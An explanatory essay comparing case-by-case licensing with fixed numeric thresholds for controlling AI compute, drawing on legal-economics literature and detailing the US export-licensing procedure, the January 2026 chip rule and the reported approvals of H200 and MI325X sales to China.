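# Case-by-Case Licensing and Fixed Thresholds in the Control of Dangerous Computing Power

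## What is controlled, and the two ways of controlling it

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of computer chips to carry out calculations. Training an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model takes so much compute that governments have begun to control compute itself. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and the European Union places legal duties on companies whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. US officials were already deciding in the 1990s which foreign buyers could have supercomputers.

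Governments can exercise this control in two ways. Under discretionary licensing, an activity needs permission, and officials decide each application by weighing its circumstances, such as who the buyer is and what the chips are for. Under a bright-line rule, the government fixes a test in advance, usually a number, and officials apply it without weighing the circumstances. Most regimes mix the two, often within a single paragraph of regulation.

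### Why compute is a target

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is published. Chips are physical objects, and advanced training needs thousands of them working together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its case for controlling AI through compute on this difference. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-center chip, draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, which makes it hard to hide. Whoever holds the chips can deny other people access, if necessary by cutting the power. An inspector can also count chips and read their speed off a data sheet, but cannot measure a research team's talent this way.

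AI chips depend on very few suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that one firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging they need. Three firms make essentially all of the high-bandwidth memory, and a single company builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits. According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of that compute in the last quarter of 2025. A government that wants to track new chips as they enter the market therefore has few suppliers to watch, which is one reason *The Closing Window* (2026) urges states to keep the supply chain narrow.

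Counting chips doesn't show how they are used. A satellite image, for example, may show a data center but not the model running inside it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some small, specialized models could be dangerous while using little compute, so controlling compute works best against dangers that require a lot of it.

### How to measure it

Chip controls measure how many operations a chip can perform each second, while training rules measure the total number of operations used to train one model. The usual unit for both is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication in the number format that most AI software uses. A chip that performs a trillion of these per second has a speed of one teraFLOPS (TFLOPS).

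US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak dense TFLOPS × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to hold each number. "Dense" excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. Many chips can work at several bit lengths, and the highest TPP counts, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) explains. Nvidia's H200 reaches about 989 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The same chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the product hardly changes. The formula therefore puts faster, less precise arithmetic and slower, more precise arithmetic on one scale. TPP leaves out memory, which matters a good deal for AI work.

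For training, the calculation is:

Training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips deliver, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the simplest case, which ignores utilization: one Nvidia A100, an older chip with a peak of 312 TFLOPS, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At an assumed utilization of 40%, 1,000 H200s running for 90 days perform 1,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 seconds, or about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

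The EU's legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the best-known American figure is 10^26. The 1,000-chip cluster would take nearly ten months to reach the first and about eight years to reach the second. So a sale large enough to interest an export official may be far too small to bring its buyer under a training rule.

### Where control can apply

A government can intervene when someone sells chips, rents out computing power, or trains a model, and the danger is different in each case.

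Controls on sales concern who holds the hardware. The US restrictions, as Del Sozzo et al. describe them, aim to constrain the military and commercial systems of potential adversaries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such controls depend on somebody being able to check how a buyer uses the chips after delivery and to detect diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold item to a buyer, place or use that the law forbids. The controls themselves provide no way to do either.

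A company that is banned from buying a chip may still be able to rent the same chip over the internet, in a data center in another country. Renting is common. As of 2026, even Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Controls on rental are meant to stop dangerous customers from getting access unnoticed, typically by making cloud companies check who their customers are and report very large jobs. Because a cloud company keeps the chips, it can also cut off a customer's access, which a seller cannot do.

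Controls on the training run address the model itself, whoever builds it. A developer in a friendly country, using chips it bought lawfully, could still produce a model that helps people write computer viruses or design pathogens. Sastry and colleagues think that waiting to regulate how people use the finished model would be too late for the worst risks, because thieves can steal a model, its owner can publish it, and running a single copy takes so few chips that nobody could reliably find it.

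### Licenses, exceptions and thresholds

A license is official permission for a particular transaction or activity that the law otherwise prohibits. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licenses to export dual-use items, which are products with both civilian and military uses. BIS officials start from a published license review policy, which calls for a presumption of approval, case-by-case review, or a presumption of denial.

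The presumption that a license review starts from matters a great deal. AI chips bound for China faced a presumption of denial until January 2026, and the law firm Fenwick describes refusal under that policy as almost certain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved some of those chips, including the H200, to case-by-case review. Exporters still need a license for every sale, but the bureau expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when denial is not presumed.

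A license exception is a standing permission to export a controlled item without applying for a license, if the exporter meets stated conditions. *Part 740* of the export regulations, administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), contains these exceptions. An exporter who uses one certifies that its conditions are met, and BIS can withdraw any exception without notice. Some exceptions are close to licenses. The one for "notified advanced computing" covers certain chips outside the top data-center class, and the exporter must give BIS 25 days' notice that includes the chip's TPP and other details. BIS then either confirms that the exception applies or requires a license application.

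A numeric threshold can work without any official. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and places whatever is above that value under more scrutiny than whatever is below it. What happens on either side is a separate choice, and a number can serve four different purposes.

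| Job | Effect of the number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Those below it escape a duty | US firms with under $500,000 in annual revenue escape certain federal record-keeping duties |
| Trigger a report | Those above it must inform the government | Executive Order 14110 of 2023, no longer in force, required notice of AI models above 10^26 operations |
| Trigger a review | Those above it must obtain a decision | Chemical plants that could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year need a US air permit |
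| Forbid | Nobody may go above it | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million |

Chip controls have also used exemptions. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let limited amounts of compute go to most of the world under a license exception. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and has not enforced it since, though another firm, Miller & Chevalier, noted in 2026 that the rule was still formally part of the regulations.

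Officials have no discretion when a threshold exempts or forbids an activity outright. A reporting threshold gives them information while the activity goes ahead. A review threshold only selects the cases they will judge individually, and this is the most common way to combine thresholds with licensing. Under the 2026 chip rule, a sale to China is eligible for case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set limit, and the exporter makes several certifications, but officials still decide whether to allow each sale.

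Researchers disagree about how much regulation should depend on training compute. Heim and Koessler consider it a crude proxy for risk, so they would use it to trigger fairly light duties, such as notification and testing, and let the test results determine most of the safety measures. Bommasani and colleagues are more skeptical and would use it as a first filter, if at all. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. A government that wants to decide beforehand therefore has few other numbers to use.

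### One order under each regime

Suppose a company abroad wants to buy 1,000 H200s for a new data center. The order comes to about 15.8 million TPP. US license applicants already have to calculate this total by adding up the TPP of every chip, according to the regulation text reproduced on CustomsMobile. Global capacity had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the order is less than one part in 15,000 of global capacity.

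In a pure threshold regime, the law might let any buyer purchase up to 20 million TPP a year (both the figure and the buyer are hypothetical). The seller multiplies the chip's TPP by the number ordered, finds that the order is under the limit, and ships it without any government decision. The check takes minutes and requires only the data sheet, the order form, and a record of what the buyer has already bought that year. The buyer could have done the same calculation a year earlier, while still choosing a site, and known that it could buy at most 1,263 chips.

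Under a fixed threshold, nobody checks who the buyer is. A hospital network and a front company for a weapons laboratory can buy the same number of chips, and the front company can register a second firm and order again to get around the limit. If the hospital network needed 1,300 chips for cancer research, its order would be refused for exceeding the limit, and no official could make an exception.

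A pure licensing regime has no fixed threshold, so the seller must apply for a license for each sale. Officials will want to know who owns the buyer, what it plans to run, how it guards the building, and who will use the chips remotely. The 2026 US rule requires much of this information, including a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia and several other countries. Officials may also draw on intelligence that neither company will see. They can refuse the front company, allow the hospital network its 1,300 chips, or approve a sale on condition that the buyer accepts inspections.

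The officials may not decide until after the buyer has had to commit to a building and a power supply. Until then, the buyer can only estimate its chances from the published review policy and what it has heard about similar cases. The officials may also decide wrongly, since a careful front company looks much like a hospital network on paper.

### Grounds of comparison

Both regimes let some dangerous orders through and stop some harmless ones. Four practical matters also affect the choice between them. Leakage is the compute that reaches forbidden users anyway, through smuggling, rental, or orders kept just under a threshold. Lobbying can target the threshold while the government is writing the rule or, under licensing, the decision on each application. Capacity is the staff, time and technical knowledge a government needs to set a sensible threshold and keep it current, or to judge every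 case well. Predictability is how well a company or another government can tell, before committing money, whether an order will be allowed.

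## The costs and errors of rules and of case-by-case judgment

Legal scholars and economists compared fixed rules with case-by-case judgment long before governments regulated compute. They usually call the flexible alternative to a rule a standard, meaning a broad instruction such as "drive at a reasonable speed". A court usually decides only after the event what a standard required in a particular case, so the driver has to guess. A licensing official decides beforehand, so the applicant can ask but has to wait for the answer.

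### What precision costs

Suppose a government wants airline pilots to retire once the risk of an accident outweighs the cost of training a replacement. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) compares three ways to write this into law. The government could ground every pilot at 60, ground any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk", or publish tables that combine age, flying hours, eyesight, blood pressure and other measurements to determine who must retire.

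Diver judges each version by its transparency (whether the words mean the same to everyone), its accessibility (how easily people can apply it) and its congruence (how well the results match the purpose). The age limit is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds many healthy pilots. "Unreasonable risk" sounds closer to the purpose, but two officials may read it quite differently. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but using them would take a lot of work.

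A government has the same choices when it controls chip exports. It could ban exports of any chip above a certain TPP, ban exports that pose an unreasonable risk to national security, or publish a table covering speed, memory, and the buyer's country and owners. The 2026 US rule for chips bound for China has elements of all three.

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) treated the precision of a law as an economic choice, and Diver loosely adapted its list of costs and benefits. Precise rules can improve compliance, because people can tell what the law requires and would-be violators see less point in evasion. They usually cost less to apply, since they cause fewer disputes, but more to write. Officials have to study the likely effects, and choosing a number exposes disagreements among legislators with different aims who could all have voted for a vague phrase.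 Errors occur either way, because officials misapply vague rules and drafters put the boundaries of precise ones in the wrong place.

Diver observes that licensing standards tend to stay vague because officials use them to predict how an applicant will behave, often in a complicated market. He expects more precision where licenses are numerous and little depends on each one, as with driving licenses. His main example of a license suited to case-by-case judgment is the national bank charter. In the 1970s the Comptroller of the Currency, the US official who grants them, received about 120 formal applications a year. Whether a new bank would fail depended on its managers, its competitors and the local economy, and the Comptroller's economists had little success modeling this. Diver therefore considers the vague criteria reasonable.

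That vagueness hurt applicants, however. The Comptroller approved 18% of applications in 1967, 66% in 1973, 45% in 1977 and 88% in 1980. Economic conditions and policy both changed over those years, but the office became more lenient well before it publicly announced the shift. Somebody planning a bank could not have learned about the shift from the official criteria.

### Why rules make mistakes

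A rule applies to a class of cases, so it depends on a generalization. A restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy customers will also turn away quiet dogs, which makes the ban over-inclusive. The ban is also under-inclusive, because it does nothing about other annoyances. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the philosopher Frederick Schauer built a theory of rules on this gap between what a rule covers and what it is for, and he does not treat such mismatches as defects. As DeCew explains in a review of the book, a generalization can become entrenched, so that it controls the decision even when the result conflicts with the rule's purpose. An official who could drop the rule whenever it gave a bad result would be deciding case by case.

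Schauer justifies accepting some bad results from rules by pointing to how rules allocate power among decision-makers. A fixed TPP limit takes the decision away from the licensing officer and gives it to whoever wrote the limit. This improves decisions if the officer is badly informed, overworked or open to pressure, but worsens them if the officer has intelligence about the buyer that nobody had when the rule was written.

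*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) questions the usual comparison of rules with case-by-case judgment by separating how complex a law is from when its content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule in advance, while an adjudicator decides the content of a standard when a case comes up. A rule can be complex, and an official with full discretion may look at only one fact. Critics who call rules crude are often comparing a simple rule with a careful judgment. A fairer test would compare a detailed export rule with an equally detailed license review, or a bare TPP limit with an officer who reads only the data sheet.

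### How often the question arises

Kaplow's central result is that a rule becomes more attractive as similar cases become more frequent. Lawmakers who write a rule do the research once, in advance, and everyone who applies it afterwards benefits. Under a standard, somebody has to do the research again in each case. A rule therefore takes more work to create than a standard but less to apply. If a question arises only once a decade, studying every possible version of it in advance is mostly wasted effort.

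A simple formula puts this together with the cost of mistakes:

Total cost = W + N × (R + E)

W is the cost of writing the instrument, N the number of cases, R the cost of reviewing one case, and E the expected cost of error in one case. R should include the applicant's costs as well as the government's. E has two parts, one for each way of going wrong:

E = (chance of wrongly allowing × harm done) + (chance of wrongly blocking × benefit lost)

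Suppose, using invented figures, that a government handles 5,000 small, similar shipments of AI chips a year, and that a wrongly allowed shipment costs society $1 million and a wrongly blocked one $50,000. A fixed limit wrongly allows 0.4% of shipments and wrongly blocks 4%, for an expected error cost of $4,000 + $2,000 = $6,000 per shipment. Licensing officials wrongly allow 0.25% and wrongly block 3%, for an expected error cost of $2,500 + $1,500 = $4,000 per shipment.

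The same government also faces ten training runs a year. A wrongly allowed run costs $1 billion and a wrongly blocked one $100 million. Because the runs differ greatly in purpose, method and safeguards, a fixed limit wrongly allows 5% of them and wrongly blocks 20%, at an expected cost of $70 million per run. Officials who study each run wrongly allow 3% and wrongly block 10%, at an expected cost of $40 million per run.

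| Invented figures for one year | Shipments, fixed limit | Shipments, licensing | Training runs, fixed limit | Training runs, licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (W) | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Cases (N) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Review per case (R) | $500 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Expected error per case (E) | $6,000 | $4,000 | $70 million | $40 million |
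| Total | $42.5 million | $71 million | $711 million | $451 million |

The fixed limit is cheaper than licensing for the shipments, even though it leads to more mistakes. Writing the limit costs an extra $9 million, but licensing costs $7,500 more per shipment, so the limit is cheaper overall after 1,200 shipments. Even if officials never made a mistake, licensing would still cost more, at $51 million.

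Licensing is cheaper for the training runs, partly because there are so few of them. It would still be cheaper at 1,000 runs a year, because the limit's extra mistakes cost far more than the reviews. This result depends on officials being able to tell dangerous runs from safe ones. If they did no better than the fixed limit, licensing would cost $751 million even with ten runs, and the limit would be cheaper. To justify their reviews, officials have to reduce the expected cost of error by more than $4 million per run. When a mistake costs $1 billion, lowering the chance of wrongly allowing a run by just over 0.4 percentage points is enough, so when stakes are high, even a small improvement in decisions can justify very expensive reviews.

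Real workloads may differ considerably from these figures. The formula also treats its inputs as fixed, but technology changes and applicants respond to the law. A later section covers the staff and expertise that each instrument needs.

### When the number goes out of date

Drafters set a threshold to suit the technology of the day. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, so a fixed training threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. Fixed chip limits tend to have the opposite problem, because ordinary products become faster and begin to exceed them. An outdated threshold produces the same mistake in case after case until someone corrects it.

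Revising a fixed limit costs money, but it may still be cheaper than licensing. In the shipment example, the government could write the limit from scratch three times a year, for a total of $62.5 million, and still spend less than on licensing. A fourth rewrite would make the fixed limit more expensive. The harder problem is the damage between revisions, which Diver counts among the drawbacks of precise rules.

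Sometimes changing a threshold's value won't help because the government is measuring the wrong thing. TPP leaves out memory, for instance, so raising or lowering a TPP limit does little to control chips whose usefulness depends on how fast they can move data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers make it possible from the start to replace the metric as well as update the value.

A fixed number suits chips as long as speed remains a good guide to what they can do and an agency can revise the limit quickly. Case-by-case judgment works better when the link between compute and danger changes faster than the government can rewrite its rules, which is more likely with training runs. But a reviewer who learned three years ago what a dangerous model looks like may apply outdated assumptions without anyone noticing, whereas an outdated number is at least visible to everyone.

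### When applicants adapt

People who know where a legal line is can arrange their affairs to stay on the right side of it. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, points out that simple commands encourage people to look for ways around them, which can force lawmakers to add complexity. Each addition makes the rule harder to apply, and after enough of them a bright-line rule begins to resemble Diver's tables.

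How easily a rule can be evaded depends on what it measures. A buyer can easily get around a yearly limit on each buyer by using a second company. A limit on the speed of a single chip is harder to evade, because designing a chip to fall just below it takes engineering work, and the resulting chip is still slower than the ones the government wanted to stop. A developer may be able to stay under a threshold for training runs by reaching the same result with less compute, or by dividing the work so that no single run exceeds the threshold.

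Licensing lets officials ask why a three-week-old company wants a thousand chips. It also gives applicants a chance to mislead officials, who don't know the applicants' real plans. A buyer can hide its real owner, describe a weapons project as weather research, or exaggerate the harm a refusal would do. None of these deceptions affects a fixed chip limit. Case-by-case judgment therefore works better against evasion when officials can check applicants' claims through intelligence or inspections. If they can't, a limit on a quantity that is physically hard to alter may be the better defense.

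### When one mistake is far worse than the other

In the shipment example, a wrongly allowed shipment does $1 million of harm. If the harm is more than $4.8 million and nothing else changes, licensing becomes cheaper than a fixed threshold, because the officials' slightly better record then saves more than the 5,000 reviews cost. Larger orders are presumably more dangerous, which is an argument for letting small orders through under a fixed limit and sending large ones to an official.

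Diver likewise expects flexible or intricate rules where misclassification is very costly, and cites American courts' refusal to accept rigid death penalty laws. His pilots, however, show how high stakes can favor a blunt rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the retirement age at 60 in 1959, while admitting that its data did not identify any particular age as the point of danger. About two decades later, a panel convened at Congress's request looked for medical tests and flight simulations that could replace the age limit. It found none that predicted a pilot's decline accurately enough, and recommended keeping the rule. Diver considered the case close, but he saw little use in complaining about a crude measure without a better one to put in its place. (Congress has since raised the age to 65.)

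A government deciding in advance whether to allow a training run is in much the same position as the FAA, because it has no finished model to test. If reviewers cannot reliably recognize a dangerous run, and the worst outcome is catastrophic, a low fixed ceiling may be safer than their judgment, but it will block many harmless runs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much society loses without those runs and on how likely the catastrophe is, and people disagree most about the likelihood. The expected error cost of a training run is therefore much less certain than that of a small shipment, and changing one guess can reverse the formula's result.

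### When officials cannot commit to saying no

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed another weakness of discretion. Officials who choose the best available action at every moment can end up with worse results than officials bound by a rule, because other people anticipate their choices. In one of the paper's examples, a government would prefer that nobody live on a flood plain, and it announces that it will not build dams there. People know that the government will find it worthwhile to protect the houses once enough are standing, so they build anyway, and the government then builds the dams.

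Training runs carry a similar danger. A government may declare that it will refuse permission for risky runs, but a developer may then spend billions of dollars on a data center and apply only when it is ready. By then a refusal would waste the investment and eliminate jobs, so approval looks better than it would have a year earlier. A developer that expects this has little reason to hold back from building. Small shipments pose less of a problem, because a seller that cannot ship ordinary chips to one buyer can usually sell them to another.

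The argument favors a fixed ceiling where applicants can spend large sums before anyone decides, but a ceiling helps only if the government will stick to it. The FAA stuck to its retirement age for pilots. Diver recounts that it promptly refused every pilot who petitioned for an exemption, without a hearing, and that the courts upheld the refusals. Numerical limits in export rules have been less durable, and BIS abandoned those in the AI Diffusion Rule within months. If a government can drop its limits that easily, companies may expect it to do so, and the limits will then not constrain them. Political pressure greatly affects which limits survive, and a later section covers that evidence.

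Licensing can reduce the problem if developers need permission before they start construction, because officials can then refuse while a refusal would waste little money. But officials would know less about the planned model at that stage, so their decisions would be somewhat less accurate.

### Principles first, then rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct application of this literature to advanced AI. It considers what the law should require of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. A principle might require that such systems be "safe and secure", while a rule might require a company to test for dangerous abilities by following a particular protocol. The choice between principles and rules differs from the choice between licenses and thresholds, because a government can impose a principle without requiring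 anyone to ask permission, and can use a compute threshold to determine which companies the principle covers. But both are choices about whether to settle the details in advance.

Schuett and colleagues place principles and rules at opposite ends of a spectrum and would choose a point on it for each requirement. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. Principles adapt better when the regulator does not know which behavior would serve its aim. For now, Schuett and colleagues would have governments rely mainly on principles, with rules for some requirements where that is already possible. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers comply, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. Over time, the law would become more rule-based.

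Kaplow's reasoning supports this order. There are few leading developers, their methods differ, and a detailed rulebook would be expensive to write before anyone knows which precautions work. A regulator learns something about what to require from each company it examines, so rules become cheaper to write later.

The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if these are wrong. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, that regulators lack expertise and information, that they are still better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

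Some of these assumptions conflict. A company whose interests differ from the public's will tend to interpret "safe and secure" in whatever way costs it least. Close oversight is supposed to prevent this, but it takes the expertise that regulators are assumed to lack. Much therefore depends on whether judging a company's safety plan is easier than writing a good rule. It may be, since a regulator can compare several companies' plans and ask why one omits a test that the others run. A regulator with two or three technical staff might still lose every argument about what "safe" means, but it could check whether a company had run a required test or reported a training run above 10^26 FLOP. Companies also differ in how well they can cope with uncertainty. One with a large legal department can manage under a vague duty that would deter a start-up from training a model at all.

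These objections are strongest in the early years, when Schuett and colleagues want regulation to rely mostly on principles. A government that cannot hire experts quickly may have to begin with the few rules it can enforce and add broader principles once it has people who can debate them.

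## How an export license for AI chips is decided

A US company that wants to sell AI chips to a Chinese buyer applies to BIS, but four departments can take part in the decision. They use the same procedure for exports of machine tools and dangerous pathogens. Most of the procedure comes from Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, and from Part 750 of the export regulations.

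### From the data sheet to the decision

The exporter starts by classifying the product. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and the entry for the most powerful AI chips, 3A090, defines them by TPP and a few related measurements. This step applies a bright-line rule, because an engineer can work out the answer from the data sheet. The classification and the destination determine whether the sale needs a license. If it does, and no license exception applies, the exporter files an online application listing the buyer, the final user, any middlemen, and the quantity, value and intended use. BIS estimates that the standard form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, though the supporting evidence for a large chip sale must take far longer to prepare.

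Officials begin to exercise judgment once BIS registers the application. The bureau has nine days to ask for more information, return the application, decide it, or refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which may review any application they wish. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

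When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair comes from the Commerce Department. The chair hears the other departments but normally decides alone. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which votes. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board and finally to the President. The whole process should take at most 90 days, but the clock stops in several situations, for example while officials wait for the applicant's answers or investigate a buyer abroad. (A later section covers actual processing times.)

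A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign an appeal, so a department with mild doubts about a sale may let the chair's decision stand. Stronger objections can delay a sale for a long time. Crosley (February 2026) wrote in *The H200 Paradox* that the State Department was blocking 400,000 H200s that Commerce had cleared for China, but that claim comes from a vendor's blog, and the licensing records released later do not settle it.

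Officials can attach conditions to an approval, such as a smaller quantity, a ban on resale, or regular reports on where the chips are. If BIS intends to refuse, it must give the applicant its reasons and allow 20 days for a reply. A refused applicant can appeal within the Commerce Department, but Congress has exempted licensing decisions from most court review.

After shipment, the exporter must keep its records for five years, and US officials may visit the buyer to check that the goods are where they should be. In China, these visits require the cooperation of the Chinese Ministry of Commerce.

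### What a presumption changes

The same officials follow the same steps under a presumption of denial and under case-by-case review, but the policy affects who has to make the argument. Under a presumption of denial, a Defense official who opposes a sale can point to the policy, and colleagues who favor the sale have to explain why this buyer deserves an exception. Under case-by-case review, the opponent has to find something wrong with the buyer, quantity or use. If the chair of the Operating Committee is not convinced, the opponent must also persuade a senior official to appeal.

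Companies respond to a policy change before officials have decided any applications under it. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Eleven days later, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent, the Chinese internet company. The new review policy took effect almost a month after that application.

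BIS can still lawfully approve a sale under a presumption of denial. A company whose chip is too fast for case-by-case review may therefore apply for a license, although it should expect a refusal.

### The rule of January 15, 2026

Under the January 2026 rule, a chip bound for China or Macau can qualify for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second. TPP does not account for memory, a weakness that the bandwidth limit partly corrects.

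The Bureau of Industry and Security named two chips as examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The manufacturers' published specifications show how they compare with the limits:

| | Limit | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Below 21,000 | About 15,800 | About 20,900 |
| Memory bandwidth | Below 6,500 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 6,000 GB/s |

AMD's chip is under the TPP limit by less than half a percent. The H200 is much further below it, and a chip 30% faster than the H200, with 30% more bandwidth, would still qualify. The rule does not explain why danger should begin at 21,000. The drafters probably took the faster of the two products they meant to allow and rounded up. If so, the limit reflects an earlier decision about which products to allow, but it has the advantage of also covering slower chips and rival products without naming them.

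A third fixed number caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of the shipments of the same chip to customers in the United States, counted from its launch until the date of the application. The limit is measured in chips in the rule's introduction and in TPP in the regulation itself, but the result is the same for a single model. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China and Macau. Because the limit is a percentage, the quantity allowed grows with every American sale. The limit applies to each product as a whole, so nothing in the rule stops one buyer from taking the entire allowance.

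The rest of the rule depends much more on judgment. Exporters have to supply nine certifications, some with fixed requirements and others that require things nobody can measure exactly.

| Subject | Fixed in advance | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | The TPP and bandwidth limits | Nothing |
| Share of sales | The 50% cap | Nothing, if the sales figures are right |
| US supply | No number | Whether exports would delay American orders, given normal lead times |
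| Foundry capacity | No number | Whether the factory would otherwise have made chips for American users |
| End use | Banned uses and lists of banned parties | Whether a buyer is in fact a military user |
| Customer screening | The buyer must describe its checks | Whether the checks are good enough |
| Remote users | The exporter must list those with ties to eight countries | What the names on the list imply |
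| Physical security | The exporter must describe it | Whether it is adequate |
| Independent testing | A US laboratory with no stake in the sale must check every shipment | Whether BIS continues to trust the laboratory |
| Final decision | Nothing | Whether to approve, and on what conditions |

A foundry makes chips for other companies, and Nvidia's is TSMC in Taiwan. Nvidia has to certify that making H200s for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. This certification is especially hard to check because it depends on what TSMC and its other customers would have done without the Chinese orders, which nobody can observe.

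The laboratory tests a sample from each batch to confirm that its speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connections to other chips are no better than the application stated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes the tests as verifying security too, but the regulation mentions only technical capabilities and functions. The tests catch mislabeled chips but provide no information about the buyer.

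The rule also depends on a chip's route. Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the country first. This allows US testing but also exposes the chips to a 25% tariff, which the President imposed the day after BIS released the rule (Mayer Brown, 2026). Exports to a Chinese company's data center in a third country, such as Malaysia, remain under a presumption of denial. Officials may therefore be more willing to approve a sale to a Chinese company in Shanghai than to the same company's data center in Kuala Lumpur, even though American inspectors can visit Malaysia more easily.

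The rule's summary limits the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, but the operative paragraphs of the legal text contain no such date. A company might therefore design a new chip just under both limits and argue that it qualifies once it has some American sales. Officials could still refuse the license, so case-by-case review reduces the damage a badly drafted threshold can do.

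### What officials approved

The law normally keeps licensing information confidential. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records on these chips under a provision that permits disclosure when secrecy would harm the national interest. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this release the most detailed disclosure since Congress passed the current export control law in 2018.

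The records run from December 2025 to May 11, 2026. Companies asked to send 3,444,160 chips to China, and BIS approved about a quarter of them, 879,868 chips across 21 applications. Even if each chip counts as only one H100, the requested chips equaled more than a fifth of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026, and the approved chips about 6%.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists nine of the approvals:

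| Buyer | Supplier | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| Tencent | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Nvidia | 43,000 |
| BYD | Nvidia | 4,000 |
| A ByteDance subsidiary | AMD | 75,000 |
| A Tencent subsidiary | AMD | 75,000 |
| DiDi | AMD | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | AMD | 75,000 |

At 40% utilization, an order of 75,000 H200s would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in about 39 days, while BYD's order of 4,000 would take about two years.

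Under the 50% cap, AMD could ship all 300,000 approved chips in the table only if it had sold at least 600,000 of the same model to American customers. That would be a lot for AMD, which has a much smaller market share than Nvidia. AMD doesn't publish unit sales, so outsiders can't check whether it has sold that many.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says work with the Chinese military. The four companies received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total approved. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that the approvals cast doubt on whether Commerce had done any serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

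The dates weaken his criticism somewhat, because only Tencent, added in January 2025, was on the Pentagon's list throughout. According to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the Pentagon listed the other three in February 2026, withdrew that list, and listed them again in June, after BIS had approved the sales. The February listing still gave officials some warning. They approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiary, 17% of the total, more than a year after Tencent was listed.

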